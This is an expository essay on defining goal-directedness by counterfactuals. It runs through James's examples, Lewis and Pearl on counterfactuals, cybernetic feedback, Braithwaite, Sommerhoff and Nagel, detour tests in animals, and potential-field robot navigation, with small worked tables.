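# Defining goal-directedness by what a system would do if circumstances changed

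## The definition and the examples behind it

Something is goal-directed, in the ordinary sense, when it acts in order to bring about a result. A falcon crosses a field to catch its prey, a heat-seeking missile turns to hit its target, and an animal's kidneys keep the water content of its blood steady. Philosophers call explanations of this sort teleological. These explanations seem odd because the result lies in the future and may never happen, so it cannot cause the behaviour. One long-standing definition avoids this problem by using a fact about the present system instead of the future result. Under this definition, a system pursues a goal if it would change its behaviour when circumstances changed, so as to still reach the same outcome.

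The easiest examples to grasp come from the psychologist William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings on a table fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never travel round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds some other way to her. James also compares air bubbles with a frog in a pail of water. The bubbles rise, and if someone inverts a jar full of water over them, they lodge under the glass, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog that needs to breathe also swims straight up, but when it meets the glass it explores, goes back down and comes out round the rim, which James described as "the fixed end, the varying means".

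Without the card and the wall, the iron and the lover behave alike in these examples, each taking the shortest path and arriving. Someone who had watched a thousand unobstructed runs would have no grounds for calling only one of them goal-directed. They differ in what they would do if something blocked their way, and that difference exists even when the path is clear.

A system is goal-directed towards an outcome if, were its circumstances to change within some range, it would change its behaviour so that it still reached that outcome. *The property of goal-directedness*, by the philosopher Matthew Tugby (2024), divides this idea into plasticity (reaching one outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and persistence (compensating for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome). *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), gives a causal version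 for use in AI safety. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that turns their observations into actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

The definition has four parts. The first is an outcome that can be described without using the word "goal", such as Romeo and Juliet being in the same place or the frog's nose being in the air. The second is a range of circumstances in which the system reaches that outcome, since no system reaches its outcome in all circumstances. The frog escapes from under an open jar but suffocates in a sealed one. The third is a change of behaviour. A falling cannonball goes through a sheet of wet paper and hits the floor, but it does nothing different because of the paper, so its reliable arrival is not a sign of a goal. The fourth is a claim about what would happen if circumstances changed, because a system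 may never meet the obstacle that would distinguish it from an object like the cannonball.

### What a counterfactual is

A claim of that last kind is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. It is easily confused with an ordinary conditional. Suppose someone finds the filings stuck to the bare magnet. She can safely say, "If there was a card in the way, the filings got round it", because she can see that they reached the magnet. She would be wrong to say, "If there had been a card in the way, the filings would have got round it." Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) explains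 the difference by what the speaker holds fixed. In the ordinary conditional, the speaker holds the known result fixed and reasons about how it came about. In the counterfactual, the speaker imagines going back and changing something, then works out what would have happened.

No one can observe what would have happened if circumstances had been different, so philosophers need an account of what makes a statement about it true. The two usual accounts are David Lewis's, from 1973, and Pearl's.

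Lewis worked with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, and ranked them by how closely they resemble the actual world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) formulates his view, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. (Lewis also counts it as trivially true when A is impossible.) Suppose no wall actually stood between Romeo and Juliet. Romeo goes home in some of the worlds that contain a wall, but those worlds also differ from ours in another way, perhaps in his affection for Juliet or his ability to climb. In the closest worlds with a wall, Romeo is the same as he is in ours, and he climbs it.

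The definition then depends on what counts as close. Lewis's standard reading keeps the past as it actually was until just before the change, and allows a small local breach of the laws of nature, which he called a miracle, to bring the change about. This rules out backtracking, his term for reasoning from the supposed change to whatever would normally have caused it. A definition of goals must rule it out too. Suppose the families of Verona build walls only after a lover has lost interest. Someone who backtracked could argue that if there had been a wall, Romeo would already have stopped caring, and so would have stayed at home. That may be true given how the families behave, but the definition concerns what Romeo would do if he still cared as he actually does and a wall were put in his way.

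Pearl replaces the ranking of worlds with a causal model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it, such a model consists of variables and of equations, each equation giving the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. An intervention sets one variable from outside: one strikes out that variable's own equation, writes in a constant, and leaves every other equation alone. James's lovers need three variables. Let W be 1 if there is a wall and 0 if there is none. Let R be 1 if Romeo takes a roundabout route and 0 if he walks straight ahead. Let M be 1 if the two of them meet. Then:

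- R = W (he goes round when there is a wall, and otherwise straight)
- M = 1 − W × (1 − R) (they fail to meet only if there is a wall and he walks straight at it)

On the actual evening W is 0, so R is 0 and M is 1. To find what would have happened with a wall, we set W to 1 and solve again, which gives R = 1 and M = 1. The filings follow the same equation for M, with the card in place of the wall, but their route does not depend on the card, so their R is always 0.

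| Case | Obstacle (W) | Route (R) | Contact (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo, nothing in the way | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Romeo, wall in the way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Romeo, wall in the way, route held straight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filings, nothing in the way | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filings, card in the way | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is a double intervention that puts up the wall and also forces Romeo to walk straight into it. He fails to reach Juliet, which confirms that when he does get past a wall to her, it is because he changed his route. The cannonball did not meet this part of the definition. In this model, Romeo differs from the iron only by one causal arrow, from the obstacle to the behaviour. The model also rules out backtracking. If R is forced to 1 when there is no wall, Romeo takes a needless detour, but W stays at 0 because its value does not depend on R.

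Pearl's full procedure handles the uncertainty in real cases in three steps. It revises beliefs about the background conditions in light of what actually happened (Romeo's walk tonight is some evidence that he is in love and able-bodied), then changes the equation, then computes the result. Pearl thinks this improves on Lewis's account because it rests on mechanisms and needs no general notion of resemblance. His example is the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." A crude measure of similarity makes the sentence false, because a world in which someone had quietly disconnected the switch is far more like ours than a world in ruins. An intervention changes only what is needed to get the button pressed, so the switch stays connected.

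Interventions also have awkward cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) reports one from Hiddleston, about a cannon that gives a flash and a bang together whenever someone lights it. Suppose nobody lit it. Most people agree that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang, but an intervention on the flash cuts its link to the lighting, so the model predicts a flash without a bang. This matters little for defining goals, since the changes of interest, such as walls, cards and jars, do come from outside the system. A bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the equations. "R = W" already contains the answer to what Romeo would do. The model keeps the reasoning consistent, but we have to justify that equation by putting up walls and watching what Romeo does, or by knowing how he works.

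On both Lewis's and Pearl's accounts, a counterfactual can be true while a more detailed version of it is false. This match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, Romeo would have got past a wall, but might not have got past one with armed guards on it. The definition therefore needs a range of circumstances, because a true counterfactual about one wall doesn't establish whether he would get past another.

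### What the definition leaves out

James himself went further, taking the pursuit of ends by a choice of means to be the mark of mind. He explained the frog's success by saying that an "idea of the yet unrealized end" helps to determine what it does. Physiologists of his time were already arguing this way about animals with parts missing. A headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, it will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere mechanism could not do this, any more than the right trigger of a shotgun will fire the left barrel because the right one is empty, and they attributed purpose to the spinal cord. Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often still escape from under a glass bell. James declined to say whether these writers had reasoned well.

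By this definition, a headless frog that switches feet is goal-directed towards getting the acid off, whether or not anything in its spinal cord is conscious. One can therefore accept the experiments without settling the dispute about consciousness.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors (1943), Braithwaite (1953) and Nagel (1961), who helped turn the idea into a theory, had a further reason for leaving things out. As Tugby explains, they had seen machines that behaved remarkably like animals, and wanted to know what a falcon and a heat-seeking missile have in common. The two share their present organisation but not their origin, since the falcon evolved and the missile was designed. Tugby calls goal-directedness on this view a "here-and-now" property. History explains how a system came to have it, but a frog that came together by accident, with everything in the right place, would still swim round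 the rim like any other.

Even when a system has a designer, the designer's intentions sometimes give the wrong answer about its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that someone might build a weapon which, contrary to the plan, homed in on innocent people. The plan would not help us predict what that weapon will do next. These writers also hoped to explain talk of goals in purely causal terms. Explaining a machine's goal by its maker's intention does not achieve this, because an intention is itself directed at an end. Tugby doubts that the reduction to causal terms works.

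### Two rival accounts

One alternative uses James's "idea of the end" as the definition, so that a system has a goal when an internal representation of some state of affairs guides what it does. This view is attractive because the goal is definite even if the system never comes close to it. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to represent anything, and it is hard to see what in a thermostat would count as a representation of a warm room. Researchers face similar problems when they try to infer an AI model's goal from its internal activations instead of its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems of demarcation in both approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

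The other alternative is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. Dennett's criterion, as MacDermott (2024) states it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. We could say that the filings want to be as near the magnet as a straight line will take them, but physics predicts the same thing more simply. If we assume that Romeo wants Juliet, we can predict a great deal that no one could hope to work out from his muscles. The criterion has to require usefulness because, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out, one can describe any system that has outputs as if it were pursuing something.

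The intentional stance and the counterfactual definition agree on James's cases but differ over what kind of fact goal-directedness is. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a truth about how well that description models it. Under the counterfactual definition, the answer depends on what the system would do, and Romeo would climb the wall even if nobody had ever tried to predict him. The two views may be closer than this suggests, because an observer whose predictions hold up when circumstances change must be getting the counterfactuals right. Kenton and colleagues also allow that their own definition can be read as an elaboration of the stance, depending on how one interprets Dennett.

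### What the four parts leave to settle

It is unclear which outcome Romeo was after. His climb brings him to Juliet, but it also gets him to the far side of the wall and out of the street, and he would have reached all three outcomes by more than one route.

It is also unclear how many circumstances the range must contain and who decides which ones. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever you release it, but few people want to say that it is trying to get there. If a frog copes with more jars than its neighbour, it is unclear whether it is more goal-directed, and by how much.

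It is also unclear what counts as a change of behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* notes that one can describe the same system as adaptive, because its outputs vary, or as fixed, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Romeo's steps change when he meets a wall, but his rule, "straight if clear, round if blocked", stays the same. Far fewer systems would qualify if the rule itself had to be open to change than if a change of steps were enough.

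The word "would" causes the most trouble. A person may sincerely be on his way to unlock a door and yet be someone who would give up if the lock looked forbidding, and it is not obvious that he had no goal before he saw it. Some goals are never reached, so there is no record of success. It is also hard to test what a system would do, because one cannot put every possible obstacle in its way. Another question is what must be inside a frog for these claims to be true of it, and in particular whether it must in some sense know that the way out is down.

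## One outcome reached by different means

The best-known early attempt to make the definition exact grew out of war work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that used tracking data to work out where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They then turned to purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), the seven-page paper that resulted, classifies behaviour and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

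### Steering by the error

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying an object through the changes it makes in its surroundings and the events that affect it, while ignoring how it works inside. They called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

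Some machines fail this test even though people designed them for a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final state. People can fire a gun at a target or at random, so hitting a target is no part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does count as purposeful, because the torpedo does the seeking. The three authors admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because they found the concept useful. They based it on voluntary action, arguing that someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the result and not the sequence of muscle contractions that produces it.

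They described the mechanism more exactly as negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. One example in the book *The Things We Do* is the cistern of a flush toilet, where the rising water lifts a float that shuts the inlet when the water reaches the right level.

A simple model shows how feedback succeeds and how it goes wrong. Suppose a torpedo's heading is off by e degrees, and at each step the torpedo turns back by g times the error, where g is the strength of the correction. Then:

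next error = e − g × e = (1 − g) × e

If the torpedo starts 8 degrees off, it has the following errors, where a minus sign means the error is on the other side of the target.

| Strength of correction (g) | Successive errors in degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Closes in steadily |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Swings past, but closes in |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings wider each time |

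Rosenblueth and colleagues described this last kind of failure in a machine built to hit a moving light. When the machine overshoots, the light turns it back harder, and it overshoots further, until it misses the light. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients bring a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

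They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback guides along the way. A snake striking at a frog doesn't qualify, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from the snake's eyes to its muscles. Their treatment of such cases is not quite consistent. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since signals from the goal must direct it at some time. The snake at least saw the frog before it struck, but another of their examples is a machine set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light, so it never receives any signal from the goal.

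The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that goals should not be defined by feedback. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Mayr held that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that the process is goal-directed because an evolved program, such as a set of instructions in DNA, guides it. One can doubt his claim about the program and still accept his point about feedback. The snake aims its strike at wherever the frog is sitting and doesn't correct it on the way.

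### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that the definitions were far too loose. The 1943 paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so Taylor pointed out that a perfectly still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the paper uses "correlation" to define a goal but never defines the word. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A driverless car that runs down a street under its own power and stops against a lamp post has reached a definite spatial relation to the lamp post, but few people would call that its purpose.

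Taylor restated negative feedback as any case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose that behaviour. This version is too broad because it includes the air resistance on a speeding car. The original version made the correction depend on the error relative to a goal, which excludes air resistance but puts the word "goal" back into the definition. To avoid both problems, one has to specify the outcome independently and then show that the system's behaviour depends on how far it is from that outcome.

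Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. One of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car that follows a man to run him down, with either a human driver or a mechanism at the wheel. The car turns whenever the man turns in both cases, so if the turning is our evidence of purpose when a human drives, it is equally good evidence when a mechanism does.

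They also criticized Taylor for offering no account of purpose. He accepted the criticism and gave an account based on belief and desire, but he still doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He added that the philosopher R. B. Perry had published virtually the same thesis as theirs in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

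Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, traces the whole dispute to the charge that talk of purpose is superfluous, since ordinary causes already explain what these machines do. Rosenblueth and colleagues already regarded a target-seeking torpedo as no less deterministic than any other machine. But if ordinary causes explain a torpedo and a falling stone equally well, a defender of purposes has to say how they differ. R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel each tried to state that difference exactly.

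### Braithwaite's variancy

Braithwaite, a philosopher of science, found the difference in the range of circumstances in which a system succeeds. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953) he considered a system that starts in some internal state, in some surroundings, and then goes through a chain of causes and effects. Let e now stand for the internal state at the start, f for the surrounding conditions, and Γ (gamma) for the type of event that counts as reaching the goal. Together e and f determine the chain. The variancy, φ (phi), is the set of surrounding conditions in which the chain ends in the goal:

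φ = {f : the chain that e and f determine ends in an event of type Γ}

For James's frog, Γ is getting its nose into the air. The set φ includes an open pail and a pail with an upturned jar in the way, but not a sealed jar. Behaviour is plastic in Braithwaite's sense if φ has more than one member.

Braithwaite used this set to explain how knowing a goal helps with prediction. Let ψ (psi) be the set of conditions that the system is likely to meet. If every condition in ψ is also in φ, we can predict that the system will reach its goal even if we don't know which conditions it will meet or what it will do in them. For example, if we release a frog at the bottom of a tank cluttered with open jars, we can be confident that it will reach the air even if we have no idea which way it will go.

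We can find out what φ contains either by working it out from causal laws or by generalising from conditions in which similar systems have reached similar goals before. Someone who can do the first could have predicted each chain directly, so the goal adds little. Braithwaite thought explanations in terms of goals were most valuable in the second case, because they let us predict results without knowing the mechanism.

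The variancy includes circumstances but not means, which is a weakness. Braithwaite left means out deliberately because he thought a system's ability to succeed in varied circumstances mattered more than its ability to succeed by varied means. But the cannonball, which reaches the floor with or without wet paper in the way, has a variancy with two members. To exclude it, a definition must also refer to what the system does in each circumstance.

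### Sommerhoff's gun and target

Sommerhoff does this by looking at how behaviour and circumstances vary together. He observed that a rat that has learned its way through a maze to some food will swim to the food box if someone floods the maze, reaching the same place by different movements. He therefore concluded, in a passage that Von Glasersfeld quotes, that to list an animal's responses in different situations is "to list the goals rather than the movements".

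His formal definition, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), uses four variables. They are easiest to follow with a gun firing at an aircraft:

- E is the circumstance that the behaviour has to match, here the course the aircraft is on when the gun fires.
- R is the response, here the gun's bearing at that moment.
- G is the later outcome, a hit.
- C is an earlier state of affairs on which both E and R depend, here the aircraft's approach as the gun's instruments register it. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common".

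R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if any change in C within some range of values would change both E and R, and their new values would always match. Values of E and R match if and only if together they lead to G.

Suppose the aircraft can take three courses and the gun three bearings, numbered so that each bearing matches the course with the same number. There are nine combinations.

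| | Bearing 1 | Bearing 2 | Bearing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1 | hit | miss | miss |
| Course 2 | miss | hit | miss |
| Course 3 | miss | miss | hit |

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby restated Sommerhoff's scheme in terms of sets. They use Z for the set of all events that may occur and G for the subset of good ones. Here Z has nine members and G has three.

A gun fixed on bearing 2 hits on course 2 and misses on courses 1 and 3. A directively correlated gun, whose bearing always has the same number as the course, hits on all three. Moving in response to the target is not enough to hit it. A gun with faulty gearing might always turn one place too far, to bearing 2 for course 1, bearing 3 for course 2 and bearing 1 for course 3, and so miss on every course.

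Suppose the aircraft actually takes course 2. The fixed gun and the correlated gun both point along bearing 2, and both hit. They differ in what would have happened if the aircraft had taken a different course.

| Had it been the case that ... | Fixed gun | Correlated gun |
|---|---|---|
| the aircraft approached on course 1 | bearing 2, miss | bearing 1, hit |
| the aircraft approached on course 3 | bearing 2, miss | bearing 3, hit |
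| the aircraft approached on course 1 and something jammed the gun at bearing 2 | miss | miss |

The jammed gun serves the same purpose as the Romeo we forced to walk straight at the wall. It confirms that the correlated gun hits on course 1 because it changes its bearing.

These counterfactuals depend on when the change happens. If a gust pushes the aircraft from course 2 to course 1 just as the gun fires, E changes but C does not, and the correlated gun misses too. In Pearl's terms, the equations are E = C and R = C, and we have to intervene on C. The counterfactuals hold if the aircraft had been heading for course 1 early enough for the gun to respond. The gun also needs a forecast, because the shell takes time to arrive. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed this as second-order prediction because it involves predicting the paths of both the shell and the target. A cat running to where a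 mouse is about to be needs only first-order prediction.

Since C comes before both E and R, the account doesn't require the future hit to cause anything. It doesn't require feedback either. The snake's strike is directively correlated with the frog's position because both depend on where the frog was sitting when the snake saw it.

A directive correlation also requires more than a record of success. A gun that chose its bearings at random would have a one in three chance of hitting on each flight. Over three flights, one along each course, it would have a 1 in 27 chance of hitting every time. If it did, its record would be identical to the correlated gun's, but its bearing might not have matched if the aircraft had taken a different course on any of those flights.

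Oddly, E and R play the same part in the definition. If the gun's bearing is directively correlated with the aircraft's course with respect to a hit, then the reverse is also true, even though the pilot is not trying to be shot down. To say which of the two is aiming, we need some further fact about how each of them works.

### Nagel's variables and the water in the blood

Nagel avoided this problem by starting with a single system and asking what happens among its parts. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he described a system by state variables, quantities whose values at a given moment settle whether the system is in its goal state, G. Suppose there are three, x, y and z, and the system is in G. Something now changes x. The system is directively organised with respect to G if two conditionals are true:

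- If x changed and y and z stayed as they were, the system would leave G.
- If x changed, y and z would change too, in such a way that the new combination of values kept the system in G or brought it back.

Both must hold over some range K of values of x. The change in x is a disturbance in the sense already defined, and the changes in y and z compensate for it.

Nagel's own example is the water in human blood. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, keeping it at about 90% water. When drinking raises the proportion of water or sweating lowers it, both organs change their rates to restore it.

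Let d be the rate at which the blood gains water from drinking, or loses it through sweating if d is negative. Let m be the rate at which the muscles release water into the blood and k the rate at which the kidneys remove it, all in the same units. The amount of water in the blood then changes at a rate of d + m − k.

| Situation | d | m | k | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
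| Drinking, organs unchanged | 4 | 5 | 5 | +4 |
| Drinking, organs respond | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Sweating, organs unchanged | −4 | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| Sweating, organs respond | −4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The rows where the organs stay unchanged correspond to Nagel's first conditional, and the rows where they respond correspond to his second. If each organ's rate can vary between 0 and 10, the two together can balance any value of d from −10 to 10. K is that interval, and the system is persistent only inside it. When d is 12, the muscles release no water and the kidneys remove it at their maximum rate, but the blood still gains 2 units.

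A net change of zero would keep the blood at 85% just as well as at 90%, so the organs' rates must also depend on how far the blood is from 90%. In Bedau's account they do, because the concentration of water in the blood directly controls both organs. The concentration therefore has to drift slightly before anything corrects it, and it hovers near 90% without staying exactly there. Theories of this kind allow for that by requiring only that a system oscillate around its goal or approach it ever more closely. (A marble in a bowl also passes this test, and Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring the variables to be independent of one another.)

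### Plasticity without persistence

The blood is both plastic and persistent. It can return to 90% from above or below, and the organs can balance the same drink in several ways, for instance with m at 3 and k at 7 or with m at 5 and k at 9.

The snake has plasticity without persistence, at least during a single strike. It can hit a frog sitting to its left or its right, so it reaches one outcome from different starting points. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake can't adjust and misses. The same goes for the correlated gun once it has fired.

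Persistence without plasticity is harder to find, because plasticity as Tugby defines it requires alternative causal paths, and these need not be different paths through space. A train with a speed governor can have plasticity in this sense even though it has only one starting point and one route. The governor compensates for hills and headwinds by letting in more steam on the way uphill and less on the way down. A journey in which a headwind makes the governor open the valve has different causes and effects along the way from one in still air. On this way of counting, any system that would compensate for even one disturbance could reach its outcome by at least two causal paths, so any persistent system is also plastic. The snake shows that a system can be plastic without being persistent.

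How persistent a system is also depends on how long we watch it. Over an afternoon of hunting, the snake is persistent too, because it can strike again after a miss. The frog's jump, which is a disturbance during one strike, just sets a new starting point for the next.

### Records and possibilities

The writers differed in how openly they relied on claims about what would have happened in different circumstances. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided such claims, describing outputs and inputs and saying that purposefulness as they defined it was independent of causality. This is hard to reconcile with their account of feedback. If the error controls the torpedo's movements, then a different error would have produced a different movement, so their account implies a counterfactual they did not state.

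Braithwaite's variancy can be read in two ways. If φ is the set of conditions from which causal laws lead to the goal, it includes conditions that never arise, and including such a condition is a claim about what would happen in it. But when the laws are unknown, Braithwaite relied on past observation to establish what φ contains. Tugby reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because under them an observer can attribute goals to a kind of system only after seeing such systems succeed along various paths and despite various disturbances. Such theories therefore have no obvious way to treat goals that systems never reach.

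Sommerhoff and Nagel both include possible circumstances, not only actual ones, in their definitions. The correlated gun differs from the lucky random one only because Sommerhoff counted values of C that never occurred. Nagel's first conditional concerns a failure that a working system prevents, so the failure may never happen in a healthy body.

Even so, Nagel expected people to recognise goals by watching. According to Okasha, one of Nagel's objections to Mayr was that we reliably judge from behaviour whether a process has a goal, although nobody can observe the program inside an organism. Okasha replies that this confuses how we find out whether something is goal-directed with what makes it so. The same reply applies to Nagel's own model. A week's measurements of someone's blood show how the kidneys responded to what that person drank, but they don't establish how the kidneys would have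 responded to a litre of water that the person never drank.

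## Getting round an obstacle

Obstacles became the standard example because they distinguish systems that otherwise behave alike, as James's wall distinguished the lover from the iron filings. They are also easy to add, move and remove, so an experimenter can test a claim about what a creature would do. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 127 studies using detour tests, on at least 96 species.

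The tests go back to the start of the twentieth century. Hobhouse let dogs see their owner through a window, but they had to go round by the door to reach him. Thorndike blocked the way of chickens and fish with wire or glass. Both thought that an animal driven only by innate mechanisms would head straight for what it saw. A decade later Wolfgang Köhler tested chimpanzees, dogs and chickens at a wire fence with a reward behind it. He valued detours because the animal has to move away from the goal to reach it, which a simple attraction to the goal would never make it do.

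### Pushed off course, or blocked

People often treat two different tests as one when they talk about overcoming obstacles. In a displacement test, something pushes the system off course and we see whether it recovers. In a blocked-route test, something blocks the system's route and we see whether it finds another. Iron filings pass the displacement test, since a filing moved slightly to one side still flies to the magnet, but they fail the blocked-route test.

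A small grid shows why the two come apart. It has five columns and five rows, and (3,2) means column 3, row 2. A system starts at (1,3), its goal is at (5,3), and it moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. A wall covers (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4). If we ignore the wall, the distance from a square (x, y) to the goal is:

distance = |x − 5| + |y − 3|

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
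|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 4 | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 4 (start) | 3 | wall | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| Row 4 | 5 | 4 | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the system takes only steps that reduce this distance. Without the wall, it reaches the goal in four steps and passes any displacement test, because wherever we put it down, some neighbouring square is closer to the goal. With the wall in place, it steps to (2,3) and stops, because the square ahead is wall and the other three neighbours are all further from the goal, at distance 4.

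A system that searches over paths does better. One way is to start at the goal and work outwards, marking each open square with the number of steps it really takes to reach the goal from there.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 8 (start) | 7 | wall | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | wall | 2 | 1 |
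| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The shortest route now takes eight steps. One such route goes through (2,3), (2,2), (2,1), (3,1), (4,1), (5,1) and (5,2) to the goal. The distances along this route, taken from the first table, are 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so two of the eight steps take the system further from the goal.

A system using the second table could reach the goal by always stepping to a lower number. So the simple rule fails because its numbers don't take the wall into account, not because it always steps to a lower one.

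If something knocks the stuck system from (2,3) to (3,1), even the simple rule takes it along the top row to the goal. Someone who saw only the start and the finish might think the system had found a way round the obstacle.

### Robots that steer by attraction and repulsion

Engineers faced the same problem with real robots. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, described the artificial potential field method, in which imaginary forces pull the robot toward its goal and push it away from obstacles. The sum of these forces determines how the robot moves. Earlier robots relied on a planning program to avoid obstacles, and it was generally far slower than the robot itself, whereas a robot can add up forces as it moves. Khatib used the method to steer a robot arm past moving obstacles.

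Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, used a version in which the pull has a constant strength and each obstacle's push weakens with the square of its distance. Suppose a robot drives straight at the middle of a wide wall, with its target directly behind. The sideways pushes from the left and right halves of the wall cancel, leaving only a push backwards. If the pull is 1 unit and the wall's push at d metres is 4/d², then:

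net forward force = 1 − 4/d²

At 4 metres the net force is 0.75 forwards, at 2 metres it is zero, and at 1 metre it is 3 backwards. The robot therefore settles 2 metres from the wall. Engineers call such a place a local minimum, because it is lower than everywhere near it but is not the lowest place overall. The square (2,3) is a local minimum on the first table. If someone drags the robot back to 4 metres, it returns to the 2-metre mark, so it recovers very well from displacement but ends up in the wrong place.

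Khatib acknowledged that cluttered surroundings could bring a robot to a stable stop before it reached its goal, and he attributed this to the method's "local perspective" of the environment. He proposed that a higher-level program should choose a series of intermediate goals, and that the forces should only move the robot from one to the next. He had never meant the method to replace planning.

Koren and Borenstein tested their version on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram wheeled robot that could travel at 0.8 metres per second. They switched off its distance sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand so they could repeat each run exactly. A U-shaped obstacle is a typical trap for such a robot. They tried rules of thumb for escaping traps but gave them up because the resulting paths were likely to be poor. Instead, one program checked for traps and started a planner when it detected one.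 This combines the two rules from the grid, going downhill until stuck and then searching.

They eventually abandoned potential fields, and in their conclusion they put more weight on a different fault. At high speed, CARMEL swung from side to side when it passed a break in a wall, like the torpedo that corrects its heading too strongly, and in a narrow corridor it swung until it crashed. Doorways also caused trouble, because the combined push from the two sides of the frame points straight back out of the opening.

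Kim and Khosla (1992), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions*, got rid of the local minima by using a harmonic function as the field. Each value of a harmonic function is the average of the values around it, so no point in open space can be lower than all its neighbours. The robot still only goes downhill, but somebody has to work out the field over the whole space first, obstacles included, so most of the work of finding a way round happens before the robot moves, as with the second table.

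### Animals at a barrier

Animals can also get stuck in front of a fence. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that Köhler's dog kept pushing at a small fence when the food lay directly behind it. Kabadayi and colleagues report that detours become easier when the food is further away or harder to see. Many species go round an opaque barrier more readily than a transparent one of the same shape. These animals can evidently make the detour, so researchers usually think they fail because the sight of the food makes it hard to turn away. Many researchers now use detour tests to measure self-control.

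Failing a detour test therefore doesn't show that an animal has no goal. The dog at the fence was presumably trying as hard as it could to get the food. Other failures have more to do with the animal's body or experience. Canaries did much worse than quails and young herring gulls in one test that required walking, perhaps because a canary would normally fly over the obstacle. Animals that have never met glass have to learn that they can't go through it. Köhler's chickens did badly at his fence, but later experimenters found chicks that were good at making detours within a few days of hatching.

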